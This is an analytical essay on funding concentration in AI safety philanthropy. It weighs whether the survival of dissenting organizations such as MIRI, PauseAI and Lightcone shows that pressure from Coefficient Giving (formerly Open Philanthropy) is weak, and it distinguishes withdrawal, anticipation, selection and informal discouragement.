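# What the survival of dissenting AI safety organizations reveals about funder pressure

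## The funders, the dissenting organizations and the inference

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and public advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including, at worst, human extinction. Some people in the field work for AI companies, universities or governments. Many others work for nonprofits that depend on donations, and most of the grant money for these nonprofits has come from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

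This dependence has worried people in the field for years. In 2021, the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported warnings that criticism like that in their paper "Democratising Risk" could cost them grants. One response is that several organizations openly pursued strategies the dominant funder did not favor and are still running. On this argument, they should have folded if the funder could make the field follow its preferences. The strength of the argument depends heavily on who else funded them.

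### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Four years later, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, started a foundation called Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures formed a partnership that became Open Philanthropy, which has been an independent organization since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its move from one main donor to several, and reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

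Most of that money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna, reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so the couple rely on the dominant funder's employees to find and vet grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given somewhat more than $300 million on those employees' advice by the time of the renaming, mostly to global health. AI safety can have received only a small part of it.

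Coefficient Giving's staff and the couple behind Good Ventures can disagree about what to fund. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The term "the dominant funder" covers both the staff and the donors, and when a group fails to get a grant, outsiders often cannot tell which of them was unwilling.

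The other funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of eleven grantmakers, covers most of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), started in 2019, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Tallinn's priorities extend well beyond research to restrictions on AI, such as data center certification, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill started in 2018, moves most of its money by making recommendations to large donors. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also fund some AI safety work. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and Manifund, an online platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023,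 lets a number of people make grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

Outside these organized funds, a few patrons give on personal judgement and are rich enough to keep an organization running almost alone. Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, are two, and Sam Bankman-Fried was a third until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Ordinary individuals give too, and some publish their reasons. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, written by one such donor, argued that some groups working on extinction risk still needed money and were among the most promising. The bulletin does not list gifts that such donors send directly to an organization.

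### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, but gives no percentage. The bulletin estimates that the dominant funder granted $400 million in 2025 and that all eleven grantmakers together granted about $554 million, so the dominant funder supplied roughly 72% of the money counted.

The $400 million numerator is uncertain. It adds up public grants from two of the dominant funder's programs, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and omits any grants the funder did not publish. An updated version of the table on Manifund gives two alternatives. The dominant funder stated in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), while its public database shows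 $324.3 million for its AI program. Replacing the $400 million with either figure, and keeping the other rows the same, changes the share only slightly.

| What the dominant funder's figure counts | Dominant funder | All eleven funders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants from two programs, 2025 | $400m | $554m | 72% |
| Its own statement of AI safety commitments, 2025 | $351m | $505m | 70% |
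| Its database entry for the AI program, 2025 | $324m | $478m | 68% |
| Expected grants, 2026 | $1bn | about $1.8bn | 56% |

The fall in the last row comes from new money elsewhere, and the dominant funder is also growing fast. Its chief executive told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that spending across all causes was already more than twice the previous year's total. But the bulletin also projects that Longview will direct $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million, and that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. One of these projections simply doubles a half-year's growth. They are also little help in explaining the choices of organizations that broke with the dominant funder in 2023 or 2024, before this money arrived. The 2025 figure is a better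 guide to those choices, though it also postdates them.

Every row counts a little money twice, for instance when one listed funder passes money through another. Every row also omits the grants of the Future of Life Institute, itself one of the dissenters, along with what AI companies spend on safety in-house and what governments spend on their AI institutes. Adding those would lower the dominant funder's share, perhaps by a lot. But a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development can hardly ask an AI company to pay for the campaign, and government institutes mostly pay for technical work. Counting only philanthropic money therefore better reflects the choice of funders that the organizations at issue had.

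Funders also differ in the size of their grants, which dollar shares don't show. The dominant funder made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. SFF made 89, averaging about $390,000, and Manifund made 234, averaging about $26,000. A group that needs a few hundred thousand dollars a year can ask several funders, but one that needs several million has very few options unless a patron steps in. The dominant funder also had the equivalent of about 70 people working on AI safety grants, compared with 13 at Longview and eight at SFF, so it had far more capacity to look for grantees than any other funder.

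Money from other donors can matter more than its share of a budget suggests. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If an organization caps Good Ventures at half of its budget and has reached that cap, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. The cap protects the organization's independence, but an organization that loses its outside donors must shrink or give up the cap.

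The field's opponents cite a different kind of figure. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture, counted more than $1 billion that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The total indicates the size of the whole effort, but it cannot measure the dominant funder's hold on the field, because it includes money from patrons who backed groups the dominant funder did not favor.

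### The dissenting organizations

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, shows what it favors most clearly in the grants it advertises. It sorts them under three aims: seeing what AI systems can do, building safeguards, and adding to the people and institutions that work on the risks. Its examples include tests that government institutes use to measure the hacking skills of AI models, data on computing power from the research group Epoch AI, work at Redwood Research on keeping untrustworthy models under control, studies of hardware security at the think tank RAND, and training programs for newcomers. None of them is a public campaign to stop AI development, although in the same essay Coefficient Giving welcomes the growing political appetite for advocacy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly reported that over the past decade the movement's wealthy technology donors spent hundreds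 of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which built a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Six organizations are often cited as dissenters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its existence on mathematical research into how to make an AI's goals safe. In January 2024 its leaders announced that its first priority was now to persuade governments to agree internationally to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Tallinn and others in 2014. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and it lobbies for binding law. Both organizations had received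 large gifts of cryptocurrency before they took these positions.

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants a prohibition on superintelligence and makes its case to legislators and the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it sponsored an episode of the popular science program SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Miotti cited a "massive awareness gap with the public" as the reason, which is nearly the opposite of the theory behind a decade of grants to elite institutions. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, goes further in the same direction, with volunteers holding street protests to demand a worldwide pause under a treaty.

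The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, drafted its own bill for federal licensing of the most powerful AI systems, whereas the dominant funder mostly preferred to pay for research and for people who could advise officials. The group has since closed, so it is not among the dissenters that survived.

Lightcone Infrastructure fits less neatly. It runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, and its quarrel with the dominant funder is more about reputation and candor than AI policy. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, its head, Oliver Habryka, said that Moskovitz grew more concerned about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which severely restricted what the funder could support. Habryka said a project had to be good and its reputational risk obviously low, because the funder's staff did not have enough contact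 with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. The breach is also incomplete, since the bulletin lists Moskovitz, alongside Tallinn, among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant program that Habryka announced in 2026.

### The inference from survival

The full argument that these organizations' survival shows that funder pressure is weak has four premises. Funder pressure here means any effect, intended or not, of a funder's preferences on what organizations do, say or become.

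1. If funder pressure were strong, open divergence from the dominant funder would be fatal to an organization, or nearly so.
2. Several organizations diverged openly and lasted.
3. The organizations that lasted fairly represent all those that diverged or wanted to.
4. Nothing but weak pressure explains why they lasted.

The conclusion is that funder pressure is weak.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. Staff of the dominant funder have come nearest, answering critics by saying that they support many people who disagree with them. But that concerns grantees, whereas the inference from survival rests largely on organizations that carried on with little or none of the dominant funder's money. Coefficient Giving's staff also wrote that other donors could correct their blind spots, that they were glad a smaller fund had been making independent grants for technical research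 while they were slow to act, and that they had sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts so that grantees would diversify their funding. A funder bent on control would be unlikely to do any of this, so it counts in favor of the view that pressure is weak. However, it is only evidence of the funder's intentions, and a funder can exert pressure without intending to.

Others have reasoned from the scarcity of dissent. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post on rival strategies for AI policy, notes how little effective funding goes to the kind of policy that might include a ban on AI research. It suggests that the dominant funder may not have wanted such policies, or that discomfort with positions outside the range of respectable opinion may be to blame, but it leaves the cause open. Arguing from survival is similarly difficult, because whether a handful of surviving dissenters is many or few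 depends on how many there would have been without funder pressure.

People usually rely on the first two premises when they make this argument in conversation, and both are plausible. When one source supplies around seven dollars in ten, losing access to it should hurt. But "fatal" may be too strong, even for a powerful funder. By the bulletin's figures, about $154 million came from other sources in 2025. An organization with a $5 million budget would need about 3% of that to live entirely on its outside option, the money it could get if the dominant funder refused it. That would be hard for a new group with no connections and easy for a group that Tallinn already likes. The danger of diverging from the dominant funder therefore varies between organizations, even if that funder treats them all alike.

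Premise 3 goes unstated because the organizations that would test it are hard to see. If six groups diverged and five lasted, divergence looks fairly safe. If thirty diverged, or would have done so with funding, and the same five lasted, Premise 2 is just as true, but five in six of the dissenters are missing. The visible organizations are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. In *The Flood*, Leicht described Washington's AI safety groups as a handful of advocacy organizations "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking". Strong pressure would produce that pattern, but a young field in which most people simply agreed would look the same.

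The existence of patrons casts doubt on premise 4 in particular. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. To use invented numbers, if a dissenting group with no patron had a 60% chance of lasting five years under weak pressure and a 10% chance under strong pressure, its survival would favor weak pressure by six to one. A group whose patron covers its whole budget might have a 90% chance in either case. The ratio would then be one, and the survival of even five such groups would be no evidence either way.

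The argument also has a gap between Premise 1 and the conclusion, which would remain even if every dissenting organization had survived. Premise 1 concerns pressure strong enough to close an organization, while the conclusion concerns pressure of every kind. An organization can survive and still give way to funder pressure, for example by dropping a campaign because its director expects the dominant funder to dislike it.

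## The forms funder pressure can take

Premise 1, that strong pressure would be fatal to open dissenters, fits withdrawal, in which a funder ends or cuts a grant that a group depends on. But a funder's preferences also affect which groups get money, what people do in the hope of keeping its favor, how fast different kinds of work grow, and what its staff advise against. The survival of dissenters is evidence against strong pressure of a given form only if such pressure would have closed many of them.

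Grant records contain little about motives, so most of the evidence is testimony. Much of it comes from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has close ties to the dominant funder. People who write there often know the funder's staff personally. They can still be wrong about why it acted, and many leave out the names and dates others would need to check their accounts.

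### Withdrawal

Withdrawal puts pressure on an organization that has come to rely on a grant and has hired staff with the money. When the grant ends, the funder declines to renew it, offers less, or offers a shorter term. The organization then has to close if it can't find another donor before its reserves run out.

The dominant funder does withdraw money. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several causes, and the funder's chief executive apologized to the grantees for the surprise. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz said the focus had narrowed because each cause took energy from him and because he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. Organizations that lost grants this way certainly felt pressure. But ending a grant because the donor no longer believes in the work is different from ending it to punish a critic, and evidence of punishment is much harder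 to find.

An organization's survival is good evidence about whether funders withdraw money over dissent when the organization relied on the dominant funder, openly diverged from it, and had no other patron to replace the money. Few such groups would survive if withdrawal were a common response to dissent. The survival of a group that never had a grant from the dominant funder is not evidence about withdrawal, because the group had no grant to lose.

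Partial cuts are harder to detect, because a group that loses a fifth of its budget and lays off four of its 20 employees still counts as a survivor. In a forum exchange about grantees who play down their concern with human extinction, one participant guessed that a project could be 20 to 30% more explicit about its views without serious risk of losing its funding. Another replied that nonprofit leaders mostly think about funding at the margin, and worry about having to lay off a few employees or give up an expansion. The first participant conceded that a more outspoken group would be on "a shorter leash".

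### Anticipation and the dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Anticipation requires no action by the funder. Someone who depends on grants, or hopes to, guesses from rumors, past grants and chance remarks what the funder dislikes, then drops a topic, softens a claim, or advises a junior colleague to do so. The funder never learns what was dropped or softened, so nobody finds out whether the guess was right.

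In 2021, Cremer and Kemp argued that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They also said the field's most influential school, which they called the techno-utopian approach, mixed moral values into what looked like scientific analysis. They wanted more diversity in the field and more democratic control over its policy recommendations.

Cremer and Kemp wrote in the forum post announcing their paper, *Democratising Risk* (2021), that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. They said some reviewers had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, told them in private that any criticism of central figures in effective altruism could lead to the loss of grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not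 know whether the fear was justified, but that a field working under such a chilling effect was "neither free nor fair".

Several grantmakers replied publicly under the post. One wrote that the criticism would not count as a "black mark" in any of their funding decisions. Another wrote that whoever had said funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These replies show what grantmakers said the funder's policy was, but they are not evidence of how it had behaved in the past, so readers who already distrusted it had little reason to be reassured.

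The most detailed defense came from a commenter who was due to start work at Open Philanthropy on 3 January and had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. The commenter was almost certainly Aaron Gertler. Coefficient Giving's profile of him shows that he joined in January 2022 after three years at the Centre, and his own forum profile shows that he worked there until 2021.

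Gertler based his argument on the funder's record. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had dozens of researchers and steady grants from Open Philanthropy. Gertler found it "inconceivable" that the funder would cut off the institute over one paper. He argued that Open Philanthropy had also funded dozens of organizations working on AI, with perhaps hundreds of scholars, some of whom must already have written things that contradicted its views. Gertler had attended private meetings of the movement's leaders and looked for evidence of retaliation. If matters were as bad as critics claimed, he expected "at least one smoking gun" beyond reports that one person feared another would be angry, but he had found none. He conceded that earlier critics had made good points about centralized funding and bad incentives.

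One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this. The authors had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and this author's own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that the fear was misplaced. But people with influence over junior researchers' grants and jobs had acted on that fear. The author wrote that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while researchers lower in the funding hierarchy did harm by acting as if it would not.

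The two sides were arguing about different forms of pressure. Gertler was looking for withdrawal of funding, which would leave traces such as a cancelled grant or a threatening email. The author was describing anticipation of the funder's reaction, which leaves almost none. If a senior scholar persuades a junior one to shelve a paper, the funder has nothing to retaliate against. The absence of documented retaliation is thus good evidence that the funder rarely punished critics, but we can infer little from it about how many papers went unwritten.

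Gertler's argument could still reduce anticipatory pressure if reassurance dispelled the fear, but for some people it evidently did not. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), a later forum post, explains why promises to welcome criticism are hard to trust. Would-be critics notice that few deep critiques get funded and that grantmakers seem to share similar backgrounds and opinions. They also hear what happened to Cremer and Kemp, so the dispute over a fear that may have been baseless gave them another reason to be afraid.

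The testimony about the reviewers also has weaknesses. Cremer and Kemp withheld the scholars' names to protect their privacy, so nobody else can ask them what they said or why. Another commenter, who admitted knowing little about the case, suggested that senior people may bring up funders as a gentler way to tell a colleague they dislike the work. The commenter offered no evidence, and other readers objected strongly, but it is possible. If a reviewer thought the paper was poor and blamed the funder to avoid a quarrel, the funder's preferences had little to do with the advice.

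A remark that Moskovitz made in the 2024 forum discussion is often the best evidence for the other side. Answering Habryka, he wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and added that he had not aimed for one and would try to mitigate it. But he began the quoted sentence by saying that he was relying on Habryka's reading of other people's feelings and beliefs, which he trusted above his own because he did not work from the funder's office. Those people seem to have been the funder's own staff, and he offered no observation of his own about grantees.

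If the people who recommend grants hold back because of what they expect the donor to think, groups that apply to them will probably learn to do the same. One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's post stayed anonymous out of fear that open disagreement "would probably destroy" any prospect of a job or grant from organizations in the movement.

Surviving dissenters are weak evidence against anticipation. They might embolden others who believed they could survive in the same way, but the organizations that diverged are by definition the ones that anticipation did not stop. The people it did stop are still working on something else, and asking them would be a better test. One reader of the 2021 post suggested an anonymous survey to find out whether many researchers held a view they were too scared to state.

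### Selection

Selection is pressure through the choice of which groups get money. At the dominant funder, a staff member makes a case for a grant and colleagues review it before it goes to the donor, usually Good Ventures, which can still refuse. Funded groups can hire, while rejected groups must look elsewhere, stay small or never start. This can move the field closer to the funder's views without anyone changing their mind.

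The evidence for selection includes the donor's own account. Moskovitz wrote that he wanted agency over the grants made with his money, and that he was tired of finding out he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also argued that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, since he did not control the funder's board and would be happy to leave it. This is a fair defense against the charge of wanting control, but the lack of other donors also explains why his choices matter so much, since a refusal does far more damage to a group with nowhere else to go.

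In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka says that a project had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation. That requirement would make selection even stricter, because a new group with an unfamiliar strategy can rarely show in advance that it won't embarrass anyone.

A funder may refuse a grant for reasons other than dislike of the applicant. Staff at the dominant funder have written that they often turn down work they consider good because another funder would suit it better or because they have other priorities that quarter. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser said the funder supported few right-of-center AI policy groups because there were too few strong proposals, not too little money. Outsiders cannot tell whether the funder rejected a group because it judged the group weak or because it disliked it.

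Gertler's comment contains a possible example of selection, though he used it to make a different point. Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which did not appear in the dominant funder's grants database. Gertler wrote that the paper could hardly cost the center its grants, because "Open Phil can't cut funding it doesn't provide". That is a good answer to the charge of withdrawal, but it leaves open why the center had no grants, which matters if the charge is selection. Gertler said he had no idea whether a difference of ideology was the reason, and one missing grantee cannot show whether it was, since the center may have had other money or never applied.

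Readers of *Democratising Risk* argued about whether a funder could ever tell a bad argument from one it disagrees with. One thought Cremer and Kemp's paper was poorly argued, though not so badly that it should cost them grants, and held that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Others answered that a judgment about quality is hard to separate from disagreement with the conclusions. Both points seem right. Funding everyone who disagrees with it would waste a great deal of a funder's money, but a funder that supports only work it finds convincing will mostly support people who agree with it, even if it is sincere.

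Another reader pointed out that rejections would be more informative if there were more funders and they deferred less to one another. If ten independent funders turn a group down, its plan is probably weak, but if one dominant funder turns it down and smaller funders then avoid it for that reason, the plan has been assessed only once.

The survival of dissenting groups is only weak evidence against selection by funders, because a funder could refuse every dissenting group that applied and those with other donors would carry on. New dissenting groups that started without a patron and grew would be better evidence, because strong selection ought to prevent most of them from doing so.

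### Faster growth of favored agendas

A funder can also change a field just by making the work it likes grow quickly. Groups that pursue a favored research or policy agenda can offer more jobs. Training programs then prepare newcomers for those jobs, and in time the people who run organizations and advise new ones are those who started their careers on that agenda. Dissenting groups keep their funding, but they compete for staff and attention with a larger group of people who take a different strategy for granted.

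Suppose two groups start with ten employees each, and grants let one grow by half every year while the other stays the same size. After five years the first has about 76 employees, and the second's share of the combined staff has fallen from 50% to about 12%. The real growth may be faster. By the funder bulletin's estimates, a dissenting organization would have to grow to two and a half times its size during 2026 to keep pace with the growth in the dominant funder's AI safety grants.

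A LessWrong commenter who supported some of Habryka's criticisms recalled that Open Philanthropy's leadership had been especially influential in steering talent toward evaluations, which test what AI models can do, and toward responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to adding safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. The commenter blamed a bias toward trusting AI companies and expected the choice to look wrong within a few years.

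This account is testimony from memory. The grant totals are public, but they don't show how much of the growth came from the funder's preference. Governments that set up AI testing institutes needed evaluations whoever paid for the research, and companies had their own reasons to prefer policies they wrote themselves. Philanthropists also normally fund what they believe in, and some people who enter the field through a favored program may later join a dissenting group. Such funding is pressure only in the broad sense that the funder's preferences change what organizations become.

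Survival has no bearing on this form at all. Every dissenting organization could last indefinitely and still represent a shrinking part of the field.

### Informal discouragement

Sometimes a funder's staff, or people close to them, tell someone that a project is a bad idea. The listener may want a grant next year, or want to work with colleagues who do, and so may treat the advice as a warning even if nobody mentions money. Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, gave the "particular power dynamics" of philanthropy as one reason he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By then he was no longer much involved in grants, and he considered people's confusion about this a significant problem.

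The LessWrong commenter who criticized the focus on evaluations made the most serious allegation of this kind. The commenter claimed to have seen the funder try to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. According to the commenter, people around the funder also checked with one another before they spoke or acted, and criticized action much more readily than inaction. The commenter suspected that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which many leading AI researchers signed, would not have appeared if its organizer, Dan Hendrycks, had been part of that circle.

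The commenter expected the funder to answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and the possible damage too great, and accepted that the trade-off was real, since people who understood the most extreme risks often knew little about policy, and vice versa. The commenter also allowed that some of this gatekeeping may have prevented harm, and credited the funder with building much of the field and starting the careers of several leaders in AI policy, especially in Britain. By the commenter's account, the blocking had become less severe over time, perhaps because the funder had come to view direct advocacy more favorably or because the advocates had found money elsewhere.

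These concessions make the commenter more credible, and the claim is first-hand. But the commenter names no project or staff member, so others cannot check whether the funder obstructed anyone or only gave unwelcome advice. The difference matters because discouraging bad plans is part of a grantmaker's job. The comment about the extinction statement is, as the commenter acknowledges, a guess about what would have happened.

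Habryka made a similar claim about funding itself. In the 2024 forum discussion, he wrote that the dominant funder had declined to support his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help other donors give, and had discouraged him from both. He wrote that most of the discouragement came from casual conversations with staff and people close to them. If he is right, informal advice slowed the creation of other funding sources, which would make every other form of pressure stronger. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded him, and that he too wanted more donors in the field. The funder has also said it welcomes independent grantmakers, which counts against Habryka's claim, and Habryka granted that it was reasonable for the funder to leave SFF to Tallinn.

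An organization's survival is weak evidence against the power of informal discouragement. If it heard a funder's advice, ignored it and survived, the advice could be resisted. But informal discouragement mostly prevents things smaller than an organization, such as a briefing or an open letter, and a group that cancels one of these continues to operate. Street protest groups are also unlikely to have asked the funder's staff for their opinion.

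### Which forms survival can test

Premise 1 holds mainly for withdrawal of funding, and only for organizations that relied on the dominant funder. The table lists the main case for each form of pressure and the kind of evidence that supports it.

| Form of pressure | Main claim or case | Kind of evidence | Does survival count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Good Ventures left several causes in 2024 | Documented, but not as punishment for criticism | Yes, if the group relied on the grant and had no patron |
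| Anticipation | Reviewers urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish | Testimony from the two authors, who withheld the reviewers' names | Slightly |
| Selection | Moskovitz wanted a say over what his money supported | Documented in his own words | Slightly |
| Faster growth of favored agendas | The funder steered talent toward evaluations and scaling policies | Testimony; the grant totals are public | No |
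| Informal discouragement | The funder restrained people from explaining AI risk to policymakers | First-hand testimony without names | Slightly |

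## What counts as dissent and what counts as survival

Premise 2 of the inference from survival is that several organizations diverged openly and lasted. But people call an organization a dissenter for at least four reasons, and an organization can last in one sense and not in another. For example, it may still file tax returns years after it gave up the project that made it a dissenter.

### Four things people call dissent

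A grantee's staff may disagree with the dominant funder's staff, for instance about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Gertler defended the funder by pointing to such disagreement among its grantees. Such disagreement poses little risk to a grantee's funding as long as it doesn't affect the work. In a 2024 LessWrong comment, Habryka named more than a dozen well-known figures, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who he thought could no longer get the funder's money. He specified in a footnote that he meant money for the work they considered most important. He thought many of them could still get paid if they worked on the funder's priorities instead.

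An organization that pursues another strategy spends its staff and money on work the funder would not have chosen. MIRI did this when it turned from mathematics to persuading governments, and PauseAI does it by holding street protests. Premise 2 depends on this kind of dissent, because a funder with strong control over the field should be able to prevent it.

The funder pays for some criticism of AI companies, though such criticism can also look like dissent from the funder, because some of the work it favors, such as responsible scaling policies, depends on the companies' cooperation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's part in a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. In 2024 Habryka had guessed, with a good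 deal of doubt, that Redwood could no longer get the funder's money, so either he was wrong or the funder changed its position.

The risk of dissent may depend on which company a grantee criticizes. Habryka thought the funder had become fairly relaxed about attacks on OpenAI, but that telling Anthropic outright to stop was slightly risky for a grantee. He said this was partly speculation, and he named no grantee that had suffered for criticizing Anthropic.

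Finally, some people criticize the funder itself, as Cremer and Kemp did. The podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, in which Habryka talks with Manifund's Austin Chen, includes the complaint that Coefficient Giving's staff no longer publish their ideas as Karnofsky once did. Such criticism is a good test of whether the funder retaliates, because it gives the funder a motive. It is less useful for studying disagreement about strategy, since someone who criticizes the funder's conduct may agree with most of its grants.

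Most of the organizations cited as survivors disagree with the dominant funder over strategy. Lightcone mainly criticizes the funder itself, although it also spent years building ways for other donors to give. Counting Lightcone and PauseAI as two cases of the same kind of dissent therefore overstates how often either kind has tested the funder's tolerance.

### Whether the divergence or the loss of money came first

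The order of events matters as much as the kind of dissent. A group's survival is evidence about whether funders punish dissent by withdrawing support only if the group relied on the funder when it dissented. If the funder dropped the group first, the group no longer risked that funding by speaking up, so its later dissent doesn't show whether current grantees face pressure. Pressure could be strong, and people might say what they think only once they no longer depend on the funder.

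MIRI probably belongs among the groups that diverged after the money ended. It had other donors by the time it announced its new priorities in January 2024, and Habryka wrote later that year that it could not get the dominant funder's support. PauseAI has demanded a pause since it began in 2023, so it had no earlier record as a grantee to put at risk. It is evidence about selection, because it shows that people can start such a group without the funder's approval. Lightcone is better evidence about withdrawal, because it was a grantee when it worked on projects that the funder's staff, by Habryka's account, thought a waste of time and money.

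### Four measures of survival

Legal existence is the easiest measure of survival to check but also the weakest, because an organization passes if it remains registered and someone answers its email. Its budget is a better guide to how much it can do, provided the figures cover all income, since a lost grant may matter little to a group that has replaced it. Its programs are the activities it runs, such as a website, a lobbying campaign or a series of grants. Its agenda is its goals and the problems it puts first.

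These measures can give conflicting results in either direction. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, is closing in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the fund's managers wrote that the managers would direct up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Habryka's new grant platform. The rest would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers chose not to pass on the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. A list of surviving organizations would leave the fund out, although much the same people will spend most of its money on much the same work.

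The opposite case, in which an organization keeps its name but changes its work, is harder to spot. It may describe its new priorities as a natural development of the old ones, and its staff may come to believe this.

### Lightcone and Lightspeed Grants

If survival means legal existence, Lightcone Infrastructure has survived. It still runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, its venue in Berkeley. But it lost part of the dominant funder's support, and a program along with it.

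Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants totaling $4.5 million over two years for work that included Lightcone's offices and LessWrong. The funder dates its earlier support to September 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* lists two grants totaling $2.96 million, also over two years. LessWrong "and exploratory work on new projects" received $2.59 million, and everything else Lightcone did received a $370,000 "exit grant".

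Averaged over their terms, the grants fell by about a third, from $2.25 million a year to $1.48 million. Without the exit grant, the later average is about $1.3 million a year. The two awards may have overlapped, in which case Lightcone felt the drop later than these averages suggest.

Habryka described the same decision in his 2024 exchange with Moskovitz. He had last asked the funder for money about 14 months earlier. After six months of delays, he wrote, the staff told him that they would not fund any project other than LessWrong. By his account, they had never asked how much the other projects would cost, and he had still been expecting to explain his plans. The grant record also allows for exploratory work, but it confirms that the funder was ending its support for the rest of Lightcone's work.

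One of those other projects was Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone launched in mid-2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), about five evaluators judged applications from individuals, nonprofits and projects without a charitable sponsor, and Tallinn was the main donor for the round. Habryka wanted the dominant funder to pay for building and running the system, and had not asked it for money to give away. He wrote that he stopped "in substantial parts" because the funder had cut its support for everything except LessWrong.

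That phrase allows for other causes, and Habryka's own account is the only direct evidence of his reasons. Tallinn could presumably have paid the running costs as well. Another participant in the discussion thought it natural for him to do so, because money from the dominant funder would have made Lightspeed look like one more channel for that funder's grants. Habryka replied that the refusal had still substantially reduced his team's ability to work on the project.

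The funder's written record gives no reason for the exit. Moskovitz did not dispute Habryka's account of it. He wrote that the field had recently lost valuable time and energy trying to diversify its funding, and that he regretted this and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". But he was writing about the field in general and did not discuss the decision on Lightspeed.

The order of events makes this a mixed case. Lightcone was working on rival funding channels before the cut, so it diverged from its funder while still a grantee, and it lost money. But the funder's staff may simply have thought the projects were poor value. Habryka made his most detailed public criticism in 2024, when the LessWrong grant probably had about a year left, but he already believed that Lightcone could not get another.

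Lightcone then turned to other donors. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Habryka argued in an appeal published on 13 December 2025 that institutional funders had reduced their contributions because of political constraints, not because they doubted Lightcone's effectiveness. He added that gifts from individuals were especially valuable because those donors were free of such constraints.

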